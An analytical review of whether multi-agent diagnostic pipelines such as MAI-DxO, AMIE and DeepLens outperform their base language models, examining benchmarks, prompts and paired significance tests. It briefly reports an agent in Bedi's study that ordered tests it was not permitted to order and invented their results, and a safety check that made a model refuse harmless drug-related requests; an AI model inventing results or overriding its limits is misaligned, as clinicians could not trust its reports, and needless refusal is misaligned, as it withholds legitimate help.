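The researchers read through cases in which the unconstrained panel and o3 alone gave different diagnoses. They found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick to its first diagnosis. They credit this difference to two of the panel's roles, Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. That explanation is plausible, but reading transcripts can't establish it. The panel's prompts also told the model to track probabilities, compare costs and check its own work, and any of those instructions might have helped without the doctor roles.

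### The scurvy case

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, an article by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026), retells an example from the study in *Science* with GPT-5 as the base model. Over several months, a patient had fallen repeatedly, developed weak legs and bruised easily. The patient's gums bled and some teeth had fallen out. Without the pipeline, GPT-5 focused on nerve disorders, including disorders of the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure. It ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors, but missed the cause.

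MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth with previous gastric bypass surgery and a diet that rarely included fruit. The surgery can reduce nutrient absorption, and a lack of vitamin C weakens the tissue that supports gums and small blood vessels. The panel identified scurvy as a possible cause and ordered a blood test for vitamin C, which confirmed the diagnosis.

GPT-5's training data almost certainly covered scurvy, and the benchmark allowed it to ask about diet and order the same test. The panel had no extra access to the patient, so its advantage in this case came from how it organized its reasoning. If one role's task is to find what the leading diagnosis fails to explain, the bleeding gums would be a good finding to raise, since a nerve disorder doesn't cause them.

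But one run of each can't separate the effect of the roles from luck, because on a second run plain GPT-5 might have asked about fruit and the panel might not have. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports that the pipeline raised GPT-5's accuracy from 78.9% to 83.2% across all 304 cases. That is a net gain of about 13 cases, so either the panel rarely solved cases that GPT-5 alone had missed, or it also missed a number of cases that GPT-5 alone had solved.

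## Telling the pipeline's contribution from the model's

A pipeline improves accuracy if it causes a base model to get more cases right than the model does alone, with everything else unchanged. To test this, the pipeline and the single model must use the same base model, cases and grader, and have access to the same findings. The single model also needs an equal budget of model calls and a prompt prepared with as much care as the pipeline's. If any of these differ, the pipeline's design may explain little of any improvement in score.

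Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO used the same model, cases and grader with and without the pipeline. But the model had a much simpler prompt when it worked alone, and the pipeline's best result came from several attempts at each case.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

If a pipeline uses a better base model than the single model it is compared with, part of its higher score comes from the better model. On SDBench, GPT-4o alone diagnosed 49.3% of the cases correctly, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6%, and a version of MAI-DxO with o3 as its base model diagnosed 79.9%. Of the 30.6-point difference between GPT-4o and MAI-DxO, 29.3 points came from changing the model and 1.3 from adding the pipeline. Comparing two releases of one model, or letting the model reason for longer inside the pipeline than outside it, is a smaller version of the same mistake.

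A pipeline and a model have to be compared on the same cases, because even sets from the same journal differ in difficulty. MAI-DxO scored 83.9% in a run on the 56 newest SDBench cases, but AI systems generally did better on those than on the full 304. Comparing that score with o3's 78.6% on all the cases would overstate the pipeline's contribution.

It also matters which cases the developers used while designing the pipeline. Microsoft's team hid the 56 newest cases until it had settled on its methods, but could adjust the pipeline after seeing results on the other 248. The pipeline kept its advantage on the hidden cases, which is reassuring, but 56 cases are too few to confirm a gain of two or three points, since each case is worth 1.8 points.

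A comparison can also mislead when the pipeline has information that the single model lacks. Suppose a pipeline could search the dental records of the man with the murmur and the single model couldn't. A better score would show that the records are useful, but a single model with the same search tool might do just as well, so the score wouldn't show that several agents reason better than one.

On SDBench, the pipeline and the single model question the same kind of gatekeeper, so neither has privileged access to the case. But unless the software saves and reuses the test results the gatekeeper invents, the two systems could order the same test and get different values. This would probably add noise without favoring either system.

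The systems being compared need the same grader because changing the grader can create or remove a gain, as it did for the MDIA pipeline. SDBench largely avoids this problem by using one judge for every system and having it grade a single diagnosis, so an answer doesn't score higher for its length or polish.

The single model's prompt is easier to neglect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* includes the prompt Microsoft used, which tells the model that it is a diagnostic assistant, explains how to format questions and test orders, and adds: "Make sure to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis." It doesn't mention cost, a ranked list of diagnoses or evidence against the leading one. The pipeline's instructions cover all three, and the team developed them with physicians, mostly using GPT-4.1.

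The researchers kept the prompt minimal to see how models perform out of the box and to treat every company's models alike. This suits ranking models, but it makes a weak control for testing a pipeline. Adding a paragraph of the pipeline's advice to the prompt might have helped the single model just as much, in which case a hospital would need a better prompt rather than a panel. This is plausible for MAI-DxO because one model writes the notes for all five roles, so much of the panel could probably fit into one long prompt.

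Finally, a pipeline that makes more model calls has more chances to find the right answer. Suppose a model scores 79% alone and 83% in a pipeline that calls it seven times per case. If running the model alone seven times and taking the most common answer also scores 83%, the roles assigned in the pipeline have not improved accuracy. Without that comparison, a developer might credit the debate between agents with a gain that comes from repetition.

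On SDBench, "equal cost" could mean equal spending on model calls, which are cheap, or on the tests the model orders. A fair comparison with repeated sampling should match the number of model calls (or the computing they use) and also report the total that the tests ordered across all runs would cost.

### The MAI-DxO results

The 2025 preprint used o3 as the main base model, and the October 2026 study in *Science* used GPT-5. The GPT-5 figures below come from Antipov, except the cost of GPT-5 alone, which comes from 字母榜. The numbers of correct cases are calculated from the percentages.

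| System | Accuracy on 304 cases | Correct cases | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | 150 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | 243 | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | 240 | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, no budget | 83.2% | 253 | $5,431 |
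| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, budgeted | 80.9% | 246 | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, cheapest reported | 79.6% | 242 | $1,303 |

All nine percentages correspond to a whole number of cases. Averages over several runs would be unlikely to do so, so each system probably attempted each case once. The scores therefore don't show how much a system's accuracy would change on a second attempt.

The preprint also reports that MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. Weaker models gained the most, so this average overstates what the pipeline adds to a strong model. Without a budget or an ensemble, o3 gained 3.3 points and GPT-5 gained 4.3. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's reasoning models gained less because they already scored high. These two results don't show the benefit shrinking as models improve, since GPT-5 gained slightly more than o3, but GPT-5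 is more than a year old and newer models may differ.

A gain can look small in percentage points when few errors remain. GPT-5 alone missed 64 cases and the pipeline missed 51, about a fifth fewer. That difference would matter to patients if it were real, so we should estimate how easily chance could produce it.

### Why the comparison should be paired

The budgeted pipeline diagnosed four more cases correctly than o3 alone, a gain of 1.3 points. If the two systems had diagnosed separate groups of 304 patients, the standard error of the difference would be:

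√(0.786 × 0.214 / 304 + 0.799 × 0.201 / 304) ≈ 0.033

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 6.4 points here, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 8. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly −2 to +10.5 points for the GPT-5 pipeline's 13-case gain, and roughly +1 to +13 points for the o3 ensemble's 21-case gain.

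This method wastes information, though, because both systems diagnosed the same patients. An easy case that both get right doesn't help to show which is better, and neither does a case that defeats both. McNemar's test therefore uses only the cases where one system was right and the other wrong. If *b* is the number that only the pipeline got right and *c* is the number that only the single model got right, the test statistic is:

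χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the pipeline made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either system, and a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

The totals for GPT-5 fix *b* − *c* at 13 but leave *b* + *c* unknown. Two invented splits, both consistent with the published totals, show why this matters:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
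|---|---|---|
| Both right | 238 | 210 |
| Only MAI-DxO right (*b*) | 15 | 43 |
| Only GPT-5 alone right (*c*) | 2 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 49 | 21 |
| χ² | 13² / 17 = 9.9 | 13² / 73 = 2.3 |

The 13-case gain is significant at the 5% level only if the two systems' results differed on 43 cases or fewer. If they differed on 17, the pipeline solved 15 cases that the other system missed and missed two that it solved, which would be strong evidence that the pipeline helps. If they differed on 73, the split would be 43 to 30, and chance could easily explain the difference.

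So the test needs each system's result on every case, or at least *b* and *c*. The preprint's chart of case-by-case scores on the 56 newest cases covers the pipeline's versions and the physicians, but not o3 alone.

The budgeted pipeline's gain of four cases is too small for any case-by-case data from these runs to show that the pipeline is more accurate than o3 alone. The strongest evidence would be four cases that only the pipeline got right and none that only o3 got right. The formula is unreliable with so few cases, but the coin-toss argument still applies, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Any other split with a net gain of four would be weaker evidence.

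### The researchers' own significance test

Microsoft's researchers did use a paired method, a permutation test. For each case, the test randomly swaps the two systems' results or leaves them alone. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled results produce a gain at least as large as the real one. When each result is either right or wrong, this is nearly the same as McNemar's test.

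The pipeline without a budget produced a significant gain for every model tested except o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. The gain for o3 fell short even though the test was one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach because only improvement is tested for. The panel may still help o3, since a real benefit of three points would be hard to detect with 304 cases.

The o3 ensemble's gain was significant (p < 0.005) and is the best evidence that the full system can diagnose more accurately than a strong model alone. But the ensemble combines the panel with repeated runs. A single panel solved 10 more cases than o3 alone, and running several panels and choosing among their answers added another 11, about half of the total gain. Repetition might also have helped o3 without the panel, but the preprint doesn't report a version in which o3 alone attempted each case several times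 and a final call chose the best diagnosis.

The cost of tests partly defends the ensemble. Its tests cost $7,184 per case across all its panels, less than o3 alone spent in one attempt. Running the plain model several times would have raised its testing bill further, unless every run ordered the same tests. An equal testing budget would not cover a second attempt by o3 with the minimal prompt, but it might if o3 were instructed to spend less, which is another reason to test a better prompt.

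### The case for cheaper testing

Antipov argues that the base model accounts for much of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors. MAI-DxO with GPT-5 scored 47 points higher than physicians who could look things up, and GPT-5 alone scored almost 43 points higher. The system's five roles therefore added only about four points to the lead.

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 points, compared with an average of 11 from adding the pipeline, so a hospital that kept an old model would probably give up more accuracy than the pipeline could restore. This weakens the paper's suggestion that a design that works with any model would spare hospitals from adopting every new release, though such a design might save them from rewriting software.

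For strong models, the researchers put more weight on cost. In the cases they read, o3 alone ordered tests that were reasonable for its current list of diagnoses, but not the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar. The panel more often considered whether a question to the patient could provide the same information. Without a budget, the panel spent 40% less than o3 alone (p < 0.005), but its accuracy gain was not statistically significant.

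The budgeted versions saved much more. With o3, the pipeline spent 69% less than the model alone and solved four more cases. With GPT-5, it spent 73% less and solved six more. The cheapest GPT-5 version spent about 85% less than GPT-5 alone and still solved two more cases. The accuracy differences are too small to mean much, but savings this large at roughly equal accuracy are unlikely to be luck.

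The cause of the savings is less clear, because the single model's prompt never mentioned money. It encouraged the model to order enough tests, and o3 did so. The pipeline had Dr. Stewardship and, in the budgeted versions, price estimates. The comparison shows that a system told to save money spends less than one that isn't. A single model with the same instructions and price estimates might have saved nearly as much.

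With o3, adding the budget to the panel lowered the cost from $4,735 to $2,397 but led to six fewer correct diagnoses. That reduction accounts for about 43% of the pipeline's total saving compared with o3 alone. With GPT-5, the budget accounts for about 52%. So roughly half of the saving came from the budget, which can be used without a panel.

Some of the rest may be explained by the pipeline's prompt, which limited how many tests it could order at once, while plain o3's prompt didn't. Smaller orders saved the pipeline money, so they would probably save plain o3 money too.

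Some of the savings may also be less useful than they look. The cheapest GPT-5 version spent $1,303 per case. If that includes even one $300 visit, about $1,000 is left for tests, though the hospital often needed a biopsy in these cases. SDBench gives no credit for confirming a diagnosis, so the pipeline may have saved money by skipping tests that a hospital would still have to run.

Claims about savings also need a stated baseline. Microsoft said its tool lowered estimated costs to a half or a third of those of existing systems, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Without a budget, the pipeline's reported cost was about two thirds that of GPT-5 alone, but higher than the $4,725 per case spent by physicians who could look things up. With a budget, its reported cost was about a quarter that of GPT-5 alone and about half that of those physicians.

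MAI-DxO seems to be a good way to make a strong model spend less on tests without losing accuracy. The evidence that it also makes the model more accurate is weaker and depends mainly on the ensemble. It isn't clear that either benefit requires five simulated doctors. The preprint reports results for different budgets, permitted actions and numbers of panels, but none for a version that removes only Dr. Challenger or only Dr. Hypothesis.

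MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, but Antipov gives no score for GPT-5 alone on the same cases, so we can't tell how much the pipeline contributed. On the journal cases, GPT-5 alone came within about four points of the pipeline. If the gap is similar for emergency patients, GPT-5 accounts for nearly all of the 80.3%.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better test would run four systems on the same cases, all with the same base model:

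- the model alone with Microsoft's minimal prompt
- the model alone with a careful prompt that asks for ranked diagnoses, contrary evidence and inexpensive tests, and that provides price estimates
- several runs of the carefully prompted model, with a final call to choose among the answers
- MAI-DxO with the same price estimates and about the same number of model calls as the repeated runs

If the careful prompt closed most of the gap in cost, the saving would come from the instructions and price estimates. If the repeated runs matched MAI-DxO's accuracy, the panel's roles would be unnecessary. If MAI-DxO still did better than both, Microsoft would have good evidence that the panel itself helps, and could remove one role at a time to find out which matter.

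The experiment would need more cases than the 304 in the journal set. If two systems' results differed on a fifth of the cases, researchers would need about 850 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.3 points with McNemar's test. Adding the 325 emergency cases would bring the total to only 629. Running each system several times on every case would help by averaging out some of the random variation between attempts.

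Much of what such a test needs is already public. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) provides code that keeps the gatekeeper and judge fixed while users change the model or the diagnostic agent. The code includes a single-model agent that uses GPT-5 by default and five synthetic cases for trying out the software. Researchers need a license for the journal cases and approved access for the emergency records. The SDBench page doesn't mention MAI-DxO, so an outside team might have to rebuild the pipeline from its published description or ask Microsoft to run it.

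Outside involvement would be worthwhile because the study's 15 researchers all work for Microsoft and own its shares, and Antipov found no independent replication as of October 24, 2026. With almost no effort, Microsoft could publish the case-by-case results it already has for GPT-5 with and without the pipeline. Anyone could then count the cases GPT-5 got right only with the pipeline and those it got right only without it.

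## Controlled comparisons of pipelines with single models

Nobody appears to have run the four-way experiment that would settle the question for MAI-DxO, but several teams have tested other pipelines against single models on the same cases, with mixed results. Pipelines usually help a model that does badly when it answers directly, and they help when they supply something the model lacked, such as drug labels or the ability to run code. Most score only a few points above or below a strong model with a good prompt. Almost all the base models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

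### Gains that depend on the prompt

*MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine prompting methods and pipelines on 862 multiple-choice questions, using four OpenAI models released between July 2024 and January 2025. It draws the questions from eight public sets and keeps only those that fewer than half of a wider set of test models answered correctly. The best result was 35.1%, from o3-mini inside MDAgents, the pipeline that routes questions by difficulty, while o3-mini alone scored 27.8%. The paper concludes that reasoning training and agent pipelines each add something the other doesn't.

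That conclusion depends on the baseline. The scores below are averages across the benchmark's nine groups of questions, and the best is 35.2%.

| Base model | Question alone | Prompt to reason step by step | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 11% | 19.7% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | about 18% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| o3-mini | about 28% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

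On all four models, MDAgents scored six or seven points higher than a prompt containing only the question. Compared with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 2.2 points higher on o3-mini, but 2.2 points lower on o1-mini and at least two points lower on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. MedAgents, the role-playing panel, scored slightly lower than the step-by-step prompt on all four models.

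The scores of models given only the question are also too low to be a fair baseline. The PubMedQA questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would get about 33% right, yet GPT-4o got 8.8%. Its score was so low because its wrong answers were among those the team used to select the questions. When a model starts with so few right answers, almost any change in how it works will raise its score. This helps every method in the table, so it's safer to compare the methods with one another than with the model alone.

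The gain for o3-mini remains in that comparison, but it is only about 19 questions. Repeated sampling doesn't seem to explain it, since taking the most common of several step-by-step answers scored 32.3%. But a simpler method scored 34.5% by having a single model reason as several personas, so most of the benefit may not need separate agents.

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence on the prompt with a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. On 200 MedQA questions, the model scored 77.5% with a plain prompt and 85.3% inside MedAgents. With a step-by-step prompt and no agents, it scored 87.3%, and a vote among several such answers scored 89.9%. A developer who compared MedAgents only with the plain prompt could therefore report a gain of almost eight points. Two points is only four questions here, so the test can't rank the closest methods.

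On open-ended PubMedQA questions graded by a language model, the plain model scored 91.2 points, MedAgents 81.6 and MDAgents 62.5. The step-by-step prompt also lowered the score, to 83.6, so extra deliberation of any kind may have led to lower grades. Agents did better on one set of multiple-choice questions about radiology images, where MedAgents scored 77.1% and the best single prompt 69.6%. But an older kind of model trained specifically on medical images scored 89.1%, so a hospital with that task would have little reason to choose either approach.

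### Large gains for small models

DeepLens, the John Snow Labs pipeline, showed the largest gain in any of these comparisons. Its base model has 7 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The model correctly diagnosed 24.0% of 915 DiagnosisArena cases on its own and 60.1% inside the pipeline.

DeepLens works in five stages. The model first turns the case into a list of facts, and later stages rely only on this list for information about the patient. Software then searches more than 200 million scholarly records for relevant literature. The model proposes about four diagnoses and lists the evidence for and against each one, quoting exactly from the list of facts. Ordinary code deletes any quotation that doesn't match the list. In the last stage, the model picks one of the proposed diagnoses.

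Bayeshi and colleagues credit the 36-point gain to "workflow design alone", but only the pipeline could search the literature. The search could also find the published case reports that DiagnosisArena's cases came from, unless the software excludes them. The pipeline removes disease names from its literature notes, which should reduce this risk, but a note describing a rare disease's distinctive features could still reveal the diagnosis. Giving the single model the same search results would show how much of the gain comes from the stages themselves.

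The 7B model's starting score is low, but it scores 89.4% on MedQA, so it seems to have a good deal of medical knowledge that it fails to apply to a long case. A pipeline that makes it list the facts and check each diagnosis against them is a sensible remedy. I expect a sizable gain to remain after a fairer test, though probably not all 36 points.

*Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the pipeline from that of better instructions. The models looked for warning signs of a dangerous headache, such as pain that peaks within an hour or swelling of the optic nerve. Five open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, each read 90 cases under four conditions. Each model worked either alone or as the coordinator of up to seven specialist agents, one for each warning sign. In both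 arrangements, it received either a bare question or the criteria from clinical guidelines.

For all five models, the specialists with guideline criteria had the best F1 score, which falls with both missed signs and false alarms. Smaller models gained more. The guidelines can't fully explain the result, because the single models had the same criteria in one condition.

The improvement may come from splitting up the task rather than from using several agents. Each specialist had to answer one yes-or-no question, while the single model had to judge all seven signs in one step, so asking one model seven separate questions might do just as well. With small models, the coordinator sometimes failed to call a specialist whose warning sign appeared in the case, so the researchers added ordinary code to call any that it had missed. Every patient in the study had at least one warning sign, so the results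 don't show how often the system would send someone with an ordinary headache for an urgent scan.

### When the best parts make a worse system

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested an obvious way to build a pipeline, combining the best model for each job. They used MIMIC-CDM, the set of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases on which Hager had tested the Llama 2 models. They divided the work into requesting findings, labeling laboratory values as high, normal or low, and ranking diagnoses. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 each did all three jobs alone for half of the patients. The team then built a pipeline from the best model for each job and ran it on the other 1,190 patients, along with the single models and 25 other pipelines.

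The pipeline built from the winning models did worse than most of the others. It diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best single model and 77.4% for the best pipeline.

| | Pipeline of winners | Best pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Requests findings | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Labels laboratory values | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Ranks diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
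| Correct diagnosis | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped before it had enough information | 84 patients | 23 patients |
| Invented test results | 165 patients | 5 patients |

For 174 patients, the best pipeline was right and the pipeline of winners was wrong. The totals imply that the reverse was true for about 58, so chance can't explain the difference.

Much of the failure stems from how the team chose the model that requests findings. They scored each candidate by dividing the share of guideline-recommended categories it covered by the number of tests it ordered, which rewards stopping early. GPT-4o scored highest, but in the pipeline it sometimes stopped without essential results, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. The diagnosing model's instructions didn't allow it to order tests, but it tried to do so for 165 patients and made up results at the same rate.

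The result is therefore less paradoxical than the title suggests. Across all 34 systems, the score for requesting findings was almost unrelated to diagnostic accuracy (rank correlation −0.06), so GPT-4o was the "best" component only by a measure that mattered little. Letting the diagnosing agent send a request back might have prevented many of the errors. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that their pipelines were basic and had no such exchange. But a hospital that buys a separate product for each job could make the same mistake, and it would find out only by testing the whole system.

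The study is also one of the better general comparisons, because it includes so many systems. When each of the 26 pipelines was compared with each of the eight single models, the pipeline was more accurate in 52.9% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The best pipeline diagnosed 21 more patients correctly than the best single model. Even that small lead is doubtful, since the best of 26 systems is more likely to owe its score to luck than the best of eight.

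### AMIE on an old model and a newer one

Google's AMIE is a pipeline for managing a patient over several visits. One agent chats with the patient. A slower agent in the background retrieves clinical guidelines, drafts four management plans and merges them into one. The chat agent runs on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that Google trained further on medical conversations.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases of three visits each. Actors played the patients in a text chat, and specialist physicians graded the results. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the specialists judged AMIE's whole plan appropriate at the first visit in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the primary care physicians. Both the specialists and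 the actors preferred AMIE more often.

The physicians' score may be easy to beat. *Nature* published the referees' reports on the manuscript, then titled *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026). One referee pointed out that the physicians worked in India and Canada, while the grading relied partly on British guidelines. Another read some of the conversations and thought one physician didn't behave like a real doctor. That referee also tried AMIE and found that it was slow and asked questions more like a medical student than a physician.

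In a third complaint, a referee wrote that nobody could tell whether AMIE's ability came from the pipeline or from the newer language model inside it, and asked for an experiment to separate the two. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports one. Google's team ran all twelve combinations of three base models and four versions of the pipeline on the 100 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients and graded the 300 visits. The table shows the share of visits with a favorable grade for the two base models that had no extra medical training.

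| What the grader judged | 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | 1.5 Flash, full pipeline | 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | 2.5 Flash, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the patient understands | 62.7% | 77.3% | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitors and adjusts treatment | 67.0% | 82.3% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Gives the probable diagnosis | 87.7% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
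| Management plan is appropriate | 77.7% | 79.0% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

The Decoder concludes that the pipeline's large advantage on the old model almost vanished on the newer one, which fairly summarizes the percentages. Replacing the base model also improved results more than adding the pipeline did, since 2.5 Flash with a basic prompt beat 1.5 Flash with the full pipeline on every line of the table.

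AMIE is meant to produce plans, but its pipeline barely improved them even on the older model, 1.5 Flash. It raised the number of appropriate plans by four in 300 visits on that model and lowered it by four on the newer one. The large gains on 1.5 Flash were in conversation, history-taking and follow-up.

In those areas, the gain shrank partly because the newer model made few errors for the pipeline to correct. For monitoring and adjusting treatment, the pipeline cut unfavorable visits from 99 to 53 (46%) with the old model and from 26 to 11 (58%) with the newer one, so it may still correct about half of these failures. The grading could also miss some benefits, because this criterion counted a "fair" visit the same as an excellent one.

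Two features of the experiment could have exaggerated the newer model's strength or hidden the pipeline's. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers, and model judges may favor answers from their own model family. The team also left out the criteria on guideline use, although retrieving guidelines is one of the background agent's main tasks. In an earlier test on 20 other cases, another Gemini judge rated the plans higher when retrieval was used, but it also preferred AMIE's plans to the reference plans at least 75% of the time, regardless of the method.

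The version of AMIE that was compared with the physicians used the specially trained model, which produced appropriate plans in only 72.3% of visits in this simulation. 1.5 Flash without that training did better with only a basic prompt. Google's team defends its choice by saying the extra training improved history-taking and diagnosis, which the simulation supports. Still, a much simpler system using a 2025 model would probably have performed better against the physicians.

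### Whether weak models gain most

The Decoder concludes from the AMIE results that, in general, pipelines help weak models most and strong ones hardly at all. The headache study and the tests in which MAI-DxO helped weaker models most are consistent with this rule. So are the DeepLens results, although DeepLens tested only one base model. In MedicalAgentsBench, however, MDAgents helped only the strongest of the four models once they had a step-by-step prompt.

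*Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also seems to contradict the rule. Its four-step pipeline has the same model list the visible findings, turn them into diagnoses, reconsider those from an internist's point of view, and combine the results. The study tested the pipeline on three models with three prompts and two sets of 50 X-rays, using macro F1, here an average across diagnoses, as the score. On one set with a detailed prompt, the pipeline raised the score of the largest model, MedGemma-27B, from 0.138 to 0.335 but lowered that of the smaller MedGemma-4B from 0.239 to 0.188.

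Size is a poor measure of weakness here, though, because the larger model had the lower starting score. Across the study's 18 pairs of scores with and without the pipeline, the pipeline raised all 11 scores that started below 0.2 and lowered six of the other seven. Some of this is probably an artifact, since with only 50 images some models will score low by bad luck and do better on any second attempt. But the pattern is strong enough to suggest that a model's starting score on the task predicts the gain better than its size or general ability does.

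The models' errors explain these results. MedGemma-27B alone often labeled abnormal X-rays as normal, and the step that made it list findings recovered some of what it had missed. CheXagent, a third model, already found most of the disease on the other set of X-rays, and the later steps removed correct diagnoses along with false ones. Its score fell from 0.457 to 0.118 with the prompt that asked only for labels.

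A model may also need a minimum level of ability to use a pipeline. The small headache models failed to call specialists. AMIE's specially trained model gained less consistently from the agents than the ordinary 1.5 Flash, and Google's team suspects that the training had made it worse at following instructions. If pipelines do require this ability, they would most help mid-level models, which can follow the steps but don't yet take them unprompted. That would also explain why o3-mini benefited from MDAgents but GPT-4o-mini didn't. This is a guess from a handful of studies, each of which used different tasks.

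A pipeline generally helps when it corrects errors that the model makes. Stronger models make fewer of the errors that pipelines built in 2023 and 2024 were designed to correct, so the same pipeline should usually help each new generation of models less.

### Tools, references and safety checks

Pipelines that supply information or access should keep their value for longer than those that only restructure a model's reasoning.

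AMIE's test on RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, gives the clearest measurement of how much references help. AMIE scored 51.7% from memory and 65.3% when it could look things up. Physicians improved by almost the same amount, from 43.8% to 57.0%. AMIE's lead over the physicians is open to doubt because Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the questions, which pharmacists then revised. The gain from references is more convincing because both AMIE and the physicians improved.

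Even here, the agents may not matter much. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 scored about as well on RxQA as the full AMIE system. When references were allowed, those models were given the right drug label, while AMIE had to find it. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to AMIE, but it still suggests that a strong model with a good search tool could score about as well.

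Zhu, He and colleagues found that tools helped in a test of 100 data-analysis tasks on hospital records. All the systems used DeepSeek-V3, but the single model could only write code, while the agent frameworks could generally also run it. In one group of 12 tasks, which required building a predictive model, the OpenManus framework got five right and the single model got one. The single model produced no result for six of these tasks, while OpenManus produced none for one. For simple data extraction, the single model did about as well as the best framework on one hospital's records and slightly worse on the other's. The frameworks' advantage probably comes from seeing an error message and trying again, which a single agent could also do if it could run code.

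Conventional models sometimes outperform language models, even those in agent frameworks. The same team tested several systems on predicting which patients would die in the hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.77 alone and 0.83 in the best agent framework. AdaCare, a conventional model built for hospital records, scored 0.94.

Access to the patient record is a stronger argument for agentic pipelines. MIRA needs its tools to order a scan or admit a patient, and would still need them however much its base model improved. But nobody has shown that several agents use this access better than one.

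Another exception may be tasks that give a single call too much work. The headache models did better when each call dealt with one warning sign, and a ward system checking fifty patients in one prompt would probably do better with fifty calls. These cases also support splitting the work, which doesn't require agents that debate.

The evidence on harm is mixed. In the CheXagent test, the pipeline cut the rate of false findings from 12.9% to 4.9%, but it also cut the share of abnormal X-rays in which the model found any of the disease present from 80% to 12%. Reporting only the first figure would make a dangerous system look safer. Safety checks can also make a model too cautious. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that applying MDIA's drug-safety check to every kind of task lowered MDIA's score by 13.8 points in a 50-task trial, because the model began refusing harmless requests that mentioned a drug.

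The most promising checks are narrow ones written in ordinary code. A rule like the one DeepLens applies to quotations could have caught many of the invented test results in Bedi's study.

### What the extra calls cost

On MedicalAgentsBench, o3-mini alone scored 27.8%. GPT-4o inside agent pipelines scored between 25% and 30%, but cost at least ten times as much per question. Shao and colleagues counted only the cost of running the models, because developers don't publish the cost of training a model to reason.

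A pipeline on a small model can cost less than one call to a large one. DeepLens uses about 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) per case and costs 0.72 cents, compared with 1.10 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.28 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Bedi's study, pipelines cost less to run than single models in 77% of the pairings, perhaps because each agent had shorter instructions and less of the case to read. Pipelines do cost more when a developer adds agents to the same model and gives each of them the whole case.

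At these prices, the pipelines cost very little compared with a blood test, but delay could matter more. DeepLens takes 24 seconds per case, which is fine for a second opinion. AMIE's background agent takes about 80 seconds for each plan, so its advice can lag a few turns behind the conversation. With the labels-only prompt, MedGemma-27B took under half a second per X-ray alone and three and a half seconds with the pipeline, a difference that adds up in a department with thousands of images.

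Routing, which sends only some cases to the pipeline, could reduce these costs. In Yang, Zhong and colleagues' best example, a perfect router would have sent 20% of the X-rays to the pipeline and scored 0.338, slightly more than the 0.335 from sending them all. Their claim to have a practical router is premature. The rule that came closest scored 0.331, but it sends an X-ray to the pipeline when the first answer has nothing in common with the correct one, which nobody would know for a new patient. A simple rule that didn't use the correct answer sent no cases to the pipeline. A trained router scored 0.162, barely above the 0.138 of the model alone, even though its inputs also included whether the first answer was partly correct.

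### Pooled results and newer models

Some reviews report much larger benefits than these studies do. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a systematic review of 20 studies of clinical agents in which every agent system beat its baseline. For single agents with tools, the median gain was 53 percentage points.

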